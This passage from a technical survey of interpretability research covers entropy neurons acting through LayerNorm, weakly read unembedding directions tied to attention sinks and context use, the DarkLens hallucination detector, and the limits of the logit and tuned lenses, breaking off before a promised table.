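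Lower confidence raises the loss slightly when the model is right and reduces it much more when the model is wrong. In the example, the loss rises from 0.018 to 0.057 if the leading token is correct, and falls from 4.02 to 2.89 if the other token is. The longer state gives a lower average loss if the leading token is wrong more than about 3.4% of the time.

A neuron can also raise confidence by shrinking the state's ignored component. If that component is −10 and the neuron adds 5, the state's total length falls from 14.1 to 11.2 and the gap grows from 2.83 to 3.58.

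In real models, these neurons only approximate a change in temperature. Directions that the unembedding matrix weights weakly still move the logits slightly, and LayerNorm adds its learned bias after the division, so the bias doesn't shrink with the rest of the hidden state.

### How researchers found the neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for important neurons among those with large weights, because weight decay should make a model keep large weights only if they reduce the loss. In a model built like GPT-2 medium, the neuron with the 15th-largest weights affected the logits more uniformly than any other neuron. This was puzzling because the neuron was in the last layer, where it could affect only the logits.

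They fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values and compared the results with those for 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. Raising the neuron's activation sharply increased both the divisor in the final LayerNorm and the entropy, but barely changed the rank of the correct token.

A neuron one layer earlier writes in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.89. Raising its activation reduced the divisor and the entropy. The neuron can shorten the state only if the state already has a component along the other neuron's direction.

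Gurnee and colleagues also found that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy, and they warned that the mechanism may be more complicated. Cancellation could explain some of these cases, but they did not test this. For example, if the neuron adds 5 to an ignored component of −10, the component shrinks to −5.

Stolfo and colleagues then examined every neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small. They computed the cosine similarity between each neuron's output weights and every token's row in the unembedding matrix, then took the variance of these values over the vocabulary. The variance is low if a neuron hardly changes the logits or shifts them all by about the same amount, which leaves the softmax output nearly unchanged. They selected six neurons with low variance and large weights. All six write almost exclusively into the dozen or so directions where the unembedding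 matrix's singular values drop to near zero.

### Testing the route through the divisor

To measure how much of a neuron's effect runs through the divisor, Stolfo and colleagues replaced its activation with its average value and recorded how much the loss changed on each token. They did this twice, first letting the divisor change as it normally would, then keeping it at its original value. The average absolute change in loss is the total effect in the first case and the direct effect in the second. The share that runs through the divisor is then

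1 − direct effect / total effect.

In the worked example, removing the ignored part raises the gap from 2.83 back to 4 if the divisor can change. If we hold the divisor at its original value, the gap stays at 2.83, so the direct effect is zero and the share is 100%.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons did not differ significantly. The two effects differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Across the last layer, the neurons with the most output in the 12 weakest directions also had the largest share of their effect acting through the divisor.

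The share for entropy neurons was about 80% in GPT-2 small, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. These percentages do not strictly divide the effect, because both measures average absolute changes. If the two routes change the loss on some token in opposite directions, they partly cancel in the total effect, and the share is too low.

Common methods for inspecting models can miss effects that act through the divisor. One of them, direct logit attribution, estimates a component's effect by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix while keeping the divisor fixed. For an entropy neuron, this gives an effect close to zero. The error can be large for other components too. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the true direct effects of GPT-2 small's attention heads on the correct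 token's logit by letting the divisor change. The estimates from direct logit attribution had an average error equal to 49% of the average size of the true effect.

### Confidence on repeated text

The strongest example in GPT-2 small is neuron 2378 in the last layer, whose role Stolfo and colleagues describe as hedging. When they capped its activation at its average value on ordinary web text, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted correctly and rose on tokens where it had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly but strongly expected "Mes" to continue as "Mesotherapy". The neuron was active there and reduced the loss.

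The neuron has a larger effect on repeated text, because a model can become very confident by copying what came before. Stolfo and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens and appended an exact copy to each. GPT-2's loss and entropy both dropped during the copy, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When they capped neuron 2378's activation at its average from the first half, the entropy during the copy fell by up to 70%.

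That is a large fraction of an entropy that was already low. The test is also artificial, because long exact copies are rare in ordinary text. In web text containing six-token sequences that repeat naturally, capping the same neuron lowered entropy by up to 20%.

The neuron's activation depends on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. Stolfo and colleagues disabled such a head in layer 5 by making it attend only to the first token of the text, which lowered the neuron's average activation during the copy from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average output during repeats lowered the activation only to about 8, even though this removed most information about which token should come next. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating. The signal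 probably passes through other components, since the induction heads had little direct effect on this neuron.

### Removing LayerNorm

If these neurons work through the divisor, they should stop working when the divisor is constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm's variable divisor. They replaced the divisor with a fixed number in one normalization at a time, ending with the final normalization, and trained the model further after each step. Replacing all the divisors at once damaged the models beyond repair.

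The resulting models predict nearly as well as ordinary ones. GPT-2 medium without LayerNorm reached a loss of 2.764 on web text, compared with 2.739 for a control model given the same amount of fine-tuning that kept LayerNorm.

Baroni and colleagues then replaced the activations of three entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages. In the original model, this lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effects were similar but weaker in the control model. In the model without LayerNorm, neither the entropy nor the loss changed measurably.

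After fine-tuning, the neurons still had large output weights that pointed mostly into the unembedding matrix's weakest directions, and the matrix's singular values were almost identical to those of the control model. The difference in effect therefore can't be due to the neurons or the weak directions disappearing.

With a constant divisor, these neurons cannot affect the output through normalization. The experiment also shows that they have no measurable effect by any other route in GPT-2 medium, and that fine-tuning did not create one. This is compatible with Xu's finding that weakly read directions can directly change the choice between likely words, because Xu studied other models, whose lowest 5% of directions mostly have much larger singular values than the near-zero ones in GPT-2.

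The models without LayerNorm also became overconfident, and losing these neurons doesn't fully explain why. Removing LayerNorm lowered the average entropy of GPT-2 medium by about 12%, from 2.86 to 2.53, while disabling the three neurons in the original model lowered it by little more than 3%. In GPT-2 small, disabling the top three neurons in the control model brought its entropy down to that of the model without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06. Baroni, Khara and colleagues still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question in *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the conference version of the work.

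The neurons don't behave the same way in every GPT-2 model. In the original GPT-2 XL, disabling the top three moved the model's confidence in the opposite direction to that seen in the smaller models.

### What the output reveals about an ignored part

Entropy neurons show that content in a direction the unembedding matrix ignores can still affect the output. In GPT-2 small, the signal that text is repeating changes the length of the final hidden state, which changes how spread out the probabilities are. Someone who sees only the probabilities can't tell why they are spread out. For example, a logit gap of 2.83 could come from a strong preference in a state lengthened by an ignored part, or from a weaker preference in a state with no ignored part.

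Someone who has both the logits and the weights can calculate the length of the ignored part. Normalization gives every state the same length before applying its learned weights, so the squared lengths of the visible and ignored parts add up to the same total for every state. In the worked example, the normalized state has length 10 and the logits determine a visible part of length 7.07, so the ignored part has length √(10² − 7.07²) = 7.07.

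The direction of the ignored part can't be recovered from the output. If the unembedding ignores only one direction, the sign of the component along it is lost. If it ignores several, only the combined length of the components along them can be recovered. In a byte-level model that ignores 3,841 directions, the 3,841 components affect the output only through that one number.

Adding a vector from the null space therefore leaves the logits unchanged after normalization, but usually changes them if it is added before. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix shrinks some directions almost to zero rather than exactly to zero. The length of the hidden state's component in those directions can still clearly affect the output through normalization, even if rounding hides the component's direction.

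### The weaker effect in Pythia

It is unclear why only 30% to 40% of the effect runs through the divisor in Pythia. Stolfo and colleagues suspect differences in architecture and training, but did not investigate them in detail.

One possible explanation is that even Pythia's weakest directions affect the logits too much. In Xu's measurements, the lowest 5% still moved the logits considerably, so a neuron that writes there would lengthen the state but also affect the logits directly. LLaMA-2 7B could then have a higher share because its singular values fall off at the very end of the spectrum, where Stolfo and colleagues looked for its entropy neurons. Confirming this would require comparing the singular values of the directions the neurons write to in each model.

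Dropout, which lowered the smallest singular values in Pythia-160M, may also change the share of the neurons' effect that occurs through the divisor, but Stolfo and colleagues did not test this.

Pythia also has neurons that change confidence by acting directly on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call them token frequency neurons because they raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One in Pythia-410M lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. In Pythia-1B, disabling token frequency neurons had about the same effect as disabling entropy neurons on how closely predictions matched overall word frequencies. In GPT-2 small, disabling entropy neurons had a much larger effect than disabling token frequency neurons. Pythia may therefore rely more on the logits to adjust its confidence, but this doesn't explain why its entropy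 neurons have such a large direct effect.

Repeating the LayerNorm experiment on Pythia would help separate the two routes. If most of the effect bypasses the divisor, disabling Pythia's entropy neurons should still change the loss when the divisor is constant.

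## Weakly read directions in the middle layers: attention sinks and use of context

A model's middle layers read the residual stream through their own weight matrices, so directions that barely affect the logits can still affect what those layers compute. If layer 10 writes along a weakly read direction, the attention heads and neurons of layer 11 can respond strongly and write the result into directions that the unembedding reads well. Researchers have found evidence of two such uses. In LLaMA-2, weakly read directions hold a vector that makes the first token attract attention. In two newer models, these directions also seem to help the model use preceding text when it processes later tokens.

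### Attention sinks

An attention head assigns a weight to every token up to the current one, then takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens. A softmax makes the weights sum to one, so the head must distribute the full weight even when no earlier token is relevant to it. In most models, much of the weight then goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Qiu and colleagues found that the first token received 46.7% of all attention in a model with 15 billion parameters, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

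*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) showed how much models depend on these sinks. To save memory, Xiao, Tian and colleagues let LLaMA-2 13B attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, and its perplexity rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters far more than their meaning.

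### The first token in LLaMA-2

Cancedda suspected that models store information about the text as a whole in weakly read directions, where it would hardly interfere with predicting the next word. To test this, Cancedda divided the singular directions of LLaMA-2's unembedding matrix into 20 equal bands by strength and built spectral filters, which keep an intermediate vector's components in the strongest bands and delete the rest. If the weakest band held only noise, deleting it should hardly raise the loss.

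In the 13B model, filtering the output of the fourth layer's feed-forward part kept the loss high until the filter let through the last 5% of directions (256 of 5,120). This layer adds a very long vector, almost entirely in those 256 directions, to the first token's state. The vector stays in the state until the last few layers cancel it and write a prediction in its place.

Cancedda then separated the effect of the first token from that of the others by swapping the filtered component with the one at the same position in another prompt, instead of deleting it. Every prompt starts with the same marker, which can attend only to itself, so its state is the same in all prompts and the swap doesn't change it. With this swap, the loss no longer dropped sharply when the filter let the last 5% through. The sharp drop returned when Cancedda filtered only the first token's state. Cancedda concluded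 that these directions mainly serve to support the attention sink.

Much of the rest of the spectrum mattered less at that stage. When Cancedda deleted a quarter of the directions after layer 12 but kept the weakest band, the average loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the same event by looking for tokens whose states have a few extremely large entries. They found that one or two early feed-forward blocks create these entries. In LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, these blocks are in the second and fourth layers respectively, the same layers where Cancedda found the sink vector forming.

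Normalization explains how such a state can become a sink. Suppose one of a state's 4,096 entries is 1,000 and all the others are 1. RMSNorm without its learned weights scales these to about 64 and 0.06. The next layer therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the smaller entries were, which gives attention heads a stable target.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes sinks to this amplification rather than to the softmax. But Sun and colleagues removed the extreme entries by changing the normalization, and sinks still formed, so some models can form sinks without the amplification.

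It is less clear why the sink vector lies in weakly read directions. Cancedda's explanation is that whatever a head takes from the sink should disturb the next prediction as little as possible. However, the head multiplies the sink's state by its own matrices before adding the result to the current token's state, so a weakly read direction at the sink doesn't have to produce one at the current token. The sink vector is also mostly gone by the time the model applies the unembedding.

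### Copying without the weakly read component

Cancedda's swap suggests that these directions matter little at later tokens, but it was not a sensitive test of whether they help a model use context, because the prompts averaged only 33 tokens and a model can predict many ordinary words without looking far back. Later tokens do have substantial content in these directions. Xu measured states at the 128th token, just before the last layer and one layer earlier. The most weakly read 5% of directions held about 8% to 33% of the total variance, which is 1.5 to 6.6 times their proportional share.

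Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested these later tokens directly in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*. They studied the lowest 5% of directions (205) in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In every experiment, they left the first token's state unchanged to separate any effect from the attention sink.

For the copying test, Kuleshova and colleagues made 128 sequences, each with 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. Both models normally predict the second half almost perfectly by copying the first. The researchers replaced each state's weakly read component with the component from the same position in another sequence, then restored the state's original length. They did this in four consecutive layers at a time.

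In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell by up to 95% and was close to zero for windows starting anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. It fell less in Llama. Swapping only the weakest 64 or 128 directions also impaired copying in Qwen, though less than swapping all 205.

Any change that damages a model badly enough will stop it from copying, so the experiment needed a control that did similar general damage. For each group of layers, Kuleshova and colleagues measured how much the swap raised the loss on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then looked for a band of directions in the middle of the spectrum that, when swapped, raised the loss by the same amount to within 0.01. The matching band usually contained many more directions, up to 3,690 in Qwen.

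The control left Qwen's copying largely intact. Llama's copying accuracy also fell more under the weakly read swap than under the control, although in layers 24 to 27 the control raised the loss on copied tokens more than the weakly read swap did. On ordinary text, most weakly read swaps left the loss near its usual level, which may be why the effect did not show up in a test based on average loss.

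### Passages that contradict memory

Copying random tokens is an artificial task, so Kuleshova and colleagues also used questions paired with passages that contradict known facts. In NQ-Swap, a passage about the actor who played Crocodile Dundee replaces Paul Hogan's name with "Gyanendra of Nepal". A model that follows the passage should give the false name a higher probability than the true one. ConflictQA works similarly. Three other datasets ask yes-or-no questions without a passage, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan, so the model must rely on facts it learned in training.

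This time they shuffled the weakly read components among the tokens of each text, again leaving out the first. The table shows how often the models favored the intended answer when the shuffling affected layers 20 to 23. The intended answer is the passage's answer in the first two rows and the true answer in the others.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, unchanged | Control | Weakly read shuffled | Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | Control | Weakly read shuffled |
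|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrities | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In Qwen, shuffling the weakly read components greatly weakened the passage's influence and hardly affected recall of facts. The control had roughly the opposite effect, so it is unlikely that the passage questions are simply easier to disrupt than the others. Llama shows the same pattern much more weakly on NQ-Swap, and the difference on ConflictQA is small.

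The effect in Qwen grows steadily as more directions are shuffled. Shuffling the weakest 32 in the same layers lowered the NQ-Swap figure to 0.76, shuffling the weakest 64 lowered it to 0.63, and shuffling the weakest 128 lowered it to 0.37. Recall of facts barely changed in any of these tests.

The results are less clear in earlier layers, where the control sometimes reduced use of the passage more than shuffling the weakly read components did, particularly in Llama. Kuleshova and colleagues point out that shuffling components between positions also disturbs word-order information, which could explain this.

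The shuffle seems to produce Qwen's low figure of 0.22 by removing the passage's advantage, without specifically strengthening the model's memory of the true answer. To check whether Qwen had switched to memory, Kuleshova and colleagues also scored a plausible name that appeared neither in the passage nor in the model's remembered answer. This unrelated name and the true name became more likely by almost the same amount.

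### Making the component larger or smaller

Swapping and shuffling replace the contents of the weakly read component. Kuleshova and colleagues also tried changing only its size. In layers 20 to 23, they multiplied it by 1 + α and the rest of the state by 1 − α, then rescaled the whole state to its original length. At α = 0.2, this increases the component's size relative to the rest of the state by a factor of 1.5.

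Enlarging the component made both models follow the passages more often, and shrinking it had the opposite effect. The gain persisted in Qwen as α increased, but in Llama it peaked around α = 0.2 and then declined, perhaps because larger changes produced states unlike those that normally occur in the model.

Applying the same scaling to the control band hardly affected Qwen. In Llama, enlarging the control band reduced use of the passage, and shrinking the band increased it. This fits the main result, because enlarging one part of the state shrinks everything else, including the weakly read component. It could also mean that the middle band itself reduces use of the passage, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

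### The Dark Matter Ratio and DarkLens

If a larger weakly read component goes with greater use of context, its size might reveal when a model is ignoring a document. Kuleshova and colleagues define the Dark Matter Ratio of a state h as

DMR(h) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖,

where P keeps only the component along the weakly read directions, which Cancedda calls "dark". If that component has length 3 and the rest of the state has length 4, the whole state has length 5 and the ratio is 0.6. A vector pointing in a random direction would have a ratio of about 0.22 for the lowest 5%.

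Their detector, DarkLens, looks for faithfulness hallucinations, which are statements that the source text contradicts or doesn't support. It combines the ratio with a score from an earlier detector, ReDeEP, that estimates how much the model draws on stored knowledge. To compute that score, DarkLens applies the unembedding before and after each feed-forward block and measures how far the resulting probabilities differ. For each generated token, the hallucination score is

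H = Σ PKS − β × DMR,

where PKS is the stored-knowledge score, summed over a chosen set of layers, and β sets the weight of the ratio. DarkLens averages H over the answer. It needs only one run of the model and no trained classifier, but Kuleshova and colleagues chose β, the layers and the number of directions using labelled examples.

On questions from the MS MARCO collection, DarkLens scored an unfaithful answer above a faithful one 77% of the time for Mistral-7B, 71% for LLaMA-2 7B and 72% for LLaMA-2 13B. Guessing would give 50%. ReDeEP reached 72%, 63% and 66% for the same models. MaxProb, a simple score based on the model's output probabilities, reached 75%, 69% and 67%, only two to five points below DarkLens. These scores varied by about two to four points between test runs.

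Results on summaries were mixed. On the news collection CNN/DM, DarkLens scored between 58% and 66%, and three other methods beat it for LLaMA-2 7B. On XSum, where the task is to write one-sentence summaries, it scored between 65% and 71% and came first or tied for first on five of six models.

The ratio alone accounts for most of the performance in many of these tests. For LLaMA-2 7B on MS MARCO, it scored 72%, compared with 50% for a ratio based on directions from the middle of the spectrum and 52% for one based on random directions. For Llama-3.1-8B on XSum, however, the ratio scored only 61%, while the stored-knowledge score reached 65%, the same as the two combined.

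The ratio generally worked better in later layers but got worse near the last one. Kuleshova and colleagues suggest that states move out of the weakly read directions there, as Cancedda saw at the first token. That is hard to reconcile with their own measurements of two other models, where these directions still made up 58% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 77% (Qwen3-8B) of the state's length in the final layer and contributed 25% and 11% of the length of the logits. Kuleshova and colleagues left the last layers out of their main swaps because of this large contribution to the output.

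### What the swaps leave open

The experiments don't show what the weakly read components encode. They might identify words to copy, mark positions in the text or control how strongly heads attend to a passage. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that the components influence attention heads, but have not tested this. One way to test it would be to record where the heads attend before and after a swap.

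*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how a swap can also have an effect that never occurs in the original model's computation. Suppose two prompts give the states (1,0) and (−1,0), and only the second entry, which is 0 in both, can affect the output. Replacing the second state's component along the diagonal direction (1,1) with the first state's component gives (0,1). The second entry is now 1, which changes the output, although swapping the entire state would have left that entry at 0.

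This happened in a real model when Makelov and colleagues searched one feed-forward layer for a direction that would change the model's choice between two names. Swapping the activation's component along that direction reduced the gap between the names' logits by 46.7%, while swapping the layer's entire activation did not reduce it at all, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026).

The risk is probably smaller in the work on context. Kuleshova and colleagues took their directions from the unembedding instead of searching for ones with the desired effect, and Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to this error. But each altered state combines parts that did not occur together, and this mismatch may cause some of the damage. The control also creates mismatched states, but with a different number of directions.

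The results also do not show that these directions are used only for context, or that the use of context depends only on them. The tests of memory use short questions with simple answers, but the model still has to read the question. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports that a single direction may govern the choice between context and prior knowledge in many models. Measuring how much of that direction lies in the weakly read subspace would show whether the two studies found the same mechanism.

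Weakly read directions may have opposite effects on copying in different layers. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy neurons, which write into these directions in the last layers, suppress copying from context. Enlarging the weakly read component in layers 20 to 23 increased copying. These results are compatible because entropy neurons work mainly through the final normalization, while a change in a middle layer can affect every later layer.

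## The logit lens and the tuned lens: what they show and miss

The logit lens converts the residual stream at a middle layer into token probabilities by applying the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix. This gives the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers added nothing. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) developed the tuned lens, a trained version that works on more models, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

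Both lenses often show a prediction forming over the layers. But either one can miss information that the unembedding preserves and later layers use, so a lens's failure to show information is weak evidence that it is missing.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

Let r(ℓ) be the residual stream after layer ℓ, and F(k) the output that layer k adds to it. In a model with L layers, the final hidden state is

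r = r(ℓ) + F(ℓ+1) + … + F(L).

The logit lens sets all the later outputs to zero and computes

W · norm(r(ℓ)),

where norm is the final normalization. At the last layer, this is exactly the model's own list of logits.

The logit lens isn't guaranteed to give meaningful results at earlier layers. A model could rotate its state at every layer and still make the same predictions, as long as each layer's weights accounted for the rotation, and the lens would then return gibberish. Residual connections make this less likely. A layer that adds nothing leaves the state unchanged, so content stays in the same coordinates unless some layer moves it. Weight decay probably helps too, because it penalizes the squares of the weights. The penalty for one change of size 2 is twice the penalty for two changes of size 1, which encourages a model to build its prediction gradually.

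In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, the readings tend to be nonsense in the first few layers, then words of the right general kind, and then the final prediction, which often appears well before the last layer. For a text that breaks off at "an aut", an early reading is "oreceptor", and the readings later settle on "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive".

Each reading from the lens covers only one position, so information that seems lost there may still be available at another. Another prompt begins with a statement that people who mention plasma sometimes mean a state of matter, then continues "Other times, when people say". The next word should be "plasma" again. At "say", the lens ranks "plasma" low through the early and middle layers, and first only in the last few. But at the first "plasma", the lens keeps ranking that token unusually high for many layers, so the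 word may have remained available there until attention copied it to "say".

### Models on which the logit lens fails

The logit lens works much less well on some other models. On a sample text, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation.

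The logit lens systematically favors some tokens, even where its readings look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large amount of text and compared them with the average of the model's final predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the divergence between the average final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models of very different size, is 0.0068 bits.

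One cause is that the logit lens leaves out the average change that later layers make to the state. Another is that the states change form between layers. Belrose and colleagues found that how the state's entries vary together drifts steadily from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the end.

### A translator for each layer

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned matrix A(ℓ) and a learned vector b(ℓ) for each layer:

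W · norm(A(ℓ) r(ℓ) + b(ℓ)).

The vector can supply what later layers add on average. The matrix converts the state to the coordinates that the unembedding uses. Belrose and colleagues call the pair a translator.

The toy unembedding with rows (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) loses no information, but the logit lens can still show a different token from the one the model predicts. Suppose, ignoring normalization, that a middle layer holds the state (−1,2) and a later layer swaps the entries to give (2,−1). The final logits are 2, −1 and 1, so the model predicts token 1. The logit lens at the middle layer gives −1, 2 and 1, so it shows token 2. A translator that swaps the two entries before the unembedding gives the final logits.

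Training starts with a translator that changes nothing, so the tuned lens is initially identical to the logit lens. It then adjusts A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction, while the model stays fixed. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because the target is the model's own prediction instead of the correct next token, learning facts that the model doesn't express would do little to reduce the divergence.

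The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens on every family of models that Belrose and colleagues tested, and much less bias. It also gave usable readings for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They then gave Pythia-12B some prompts with an added instruction to print a wrong answer, and tried to detect those prompts from how the answers' probabilities changed across layers. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two detectors based on the tuned lens ranked an altered prompt as more unusual than a normal one at least 99% of the time, compared with 89% and 61% for the same detectors with the logit lens. But a simpler method that used the middle layer's states directly reached 100%, so the task didn't require a lens.

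The training target can lead a translator to hide intermediate steps. If a model first identifies that a question is about France and then answers "Paris", a translator could learn to turn states about France straight into "Paris". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey of methods for inspecting models, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does, which is one motive for the newer Jacobian lens.

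### Why content may not appear

Some of the information in a hidden state lies in directions that the unembedding matrix gives little weight. The logit lens uses the same matrix, so this information has little effect on its output. A large component in these directions also shrinks the contribution of everything else to the logits, because the final normalization divides the whole vector by its size. This should happen at the first token in LLaMA-2, where the hidden state contains a large attention-sink vector.

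Other content is in coordinates that later layers translate. The unembedding may turn it into high logits for the wrong tokens, as in the toy example. A tuned lens can reveal such content if a matrix and a constant are enough to translate it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the score for how well a lens reads geography answers was 0.26 with the logit lens and 0.70 with the tuned lens. But later layers can also make changes that no single matrix can reproduce.

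Content may also be spread over many tokens. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. If a lens shows only "photo", a reader can't tell whether the model is representing photoperiodism or photography. A pattern can also consist of small changes to thousands of logits, in which case the full list of logits contains it but a list of the top ten tokens doesn't.

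Finally, a state may contain information that isn't about any token, such as how far into a text the model is, or that the next step is to translate something into French. If the unembedding has full rank, this information still changes the logits, so the lens will promote some tokens, but those tokens may be unrelated to it.

Of the ways a lens can fail, only weak reading depends on the unembedding's singular values. A matrix that amplified every direction equally would still decode translated coordinates incorrectly, split long words into pieces and assign meaningless tokens to content that isn't about words. We therefore can't infer how much the unembedding discards from a lens that shows nothing useful.

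### Rebuilding a task from its tokens

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how much of a vector's effect its decoded tokens capture. They gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, prompts with worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites. They identified ten attention heads that carried information about the task, averaged each head's output over many such prompts, and summed the averages to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the state at layer 9 raised average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts that contained no examples.

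They then applied the model's output step directly to the vectors. The vector for naming capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The one for plurals gave plural nouns, and the one for opposites gave words related to reversal, such as "negate". The vector for French translation gave mostly meaningless fragments, even though adding it made the model translate.

To test whether these tokens were enough, Todd and colleagues searched for new vectors that would decode to the same probabilities, either for the top 100 tokens or for all of the roughly 50,000. They then added these vectors to the model in place of the originals.

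| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalizing a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital of a country | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Averaged over the tasks, accuracy was 52% with the original vectors, 17% with vectors rebuilt from 100 tokens and 33% with vectors rebuilt from all tokens. For French translation, the full distribution preserved nearly the whole effect, although its top tokens were meaningless to a human reader, so most of what the top 100 missed was spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The capital-naming task showed the opposite pattern, but its results varied by 15 to 19 points.

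*AlgoTrace* (2025) repeated the top-100 test on vectors for reasoning steps, and the rebuilt vectors almost always had a smaller effect than the originals.

These losses don't prove that the unembedding discards part of the vector, because some loss of function is expected even when the matrix ignores no direction. The log-ratio theorem that Nazir and colleagues used implies that exact probabilities for all tokens would determine the normalized vector if the matrix has full rank. But the rebuilt vectors matched the full distributions only closely, with KL divergences of about 0.002 to 0.015. Even that small a mismatch allows sizeable errors in directions that hardly affect the probabilities, and the middle layers may respond strongly to those directions. The final normalization also removes the vector's length, which matters when the vector is added to a state.

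### Effective vectors and unreadable answers

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared function vectors with the logit lens on 12 tasks in six models, or 72 task-model combinations. It used a simpler kind of function vector, the average state on prompts with examples minus the average state on prompts without them. In 10 combinations, adding the vector produced the right answer more than 10% of the time, but the lens placed the answer among its top ten tokens less than 10% of the time at every layer. The reverse happened in only three.

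In the most striking case, a vector for naming capitals gave Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 88%, while the lens never scored above 5.6%. The two figures aren't directly comparable. Nadaf took the lens readings without adding the vector, so the model may not have been about to name the capital. A second set of readings, taken after adding the vector, reached only 7.8%. But Nadaf counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens readings covered only the next token. At the last layer, the lens is the model's own next-token prediction, so a low score there suggests that the answer often came later in the generated text or began with a different token from the one Nadaf checked.

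Nadaf also tried a restricted tuned lens, and 13 of 14 gaps remained. Its translators could rescale and shift each entry of the state but couldn't mix entries. They couldn't have undone even the swap in the toy example, so this test doesn't rule out a change of coordinates.

A small neural network trained on the states did recover the answers in five of the ten cases. In one case, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B had to give a word's first letter. Both lenses found the letter in their top ten only 8% of the time, but the network did so 91% of the time at layer 38 of 42, for words it had not seen in training. A control network trained on shuffled answers reached 35%. The state therefore contained the information in a form that the lenses couldn't decode.

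### Letter counts that don't reach the answer

Content can also be readable in earlier layers and still fail to determine the answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, how often a letter occurs in a word. A typical prompt was "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1.

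The states nevertheless contained the counts. Datta and colleagues trained linear probes on some words and tested them on others. At the last token of the word, the probes found the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers of every model, including on prompts that the model answered incorrectly. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes' accuracy was below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Some of the information had therefore become harder to read by that position, before the model applied the unembedding.

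Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 incorrect answers from each of two models. At each layer, they measured the gap

P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer).

The gap grew sharply near the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's usual wrong answer by about 30 percentage points, compared with 7 in LLaMA-3.2-3B. The table shows how much individual parts of the last two layers widened the gap.

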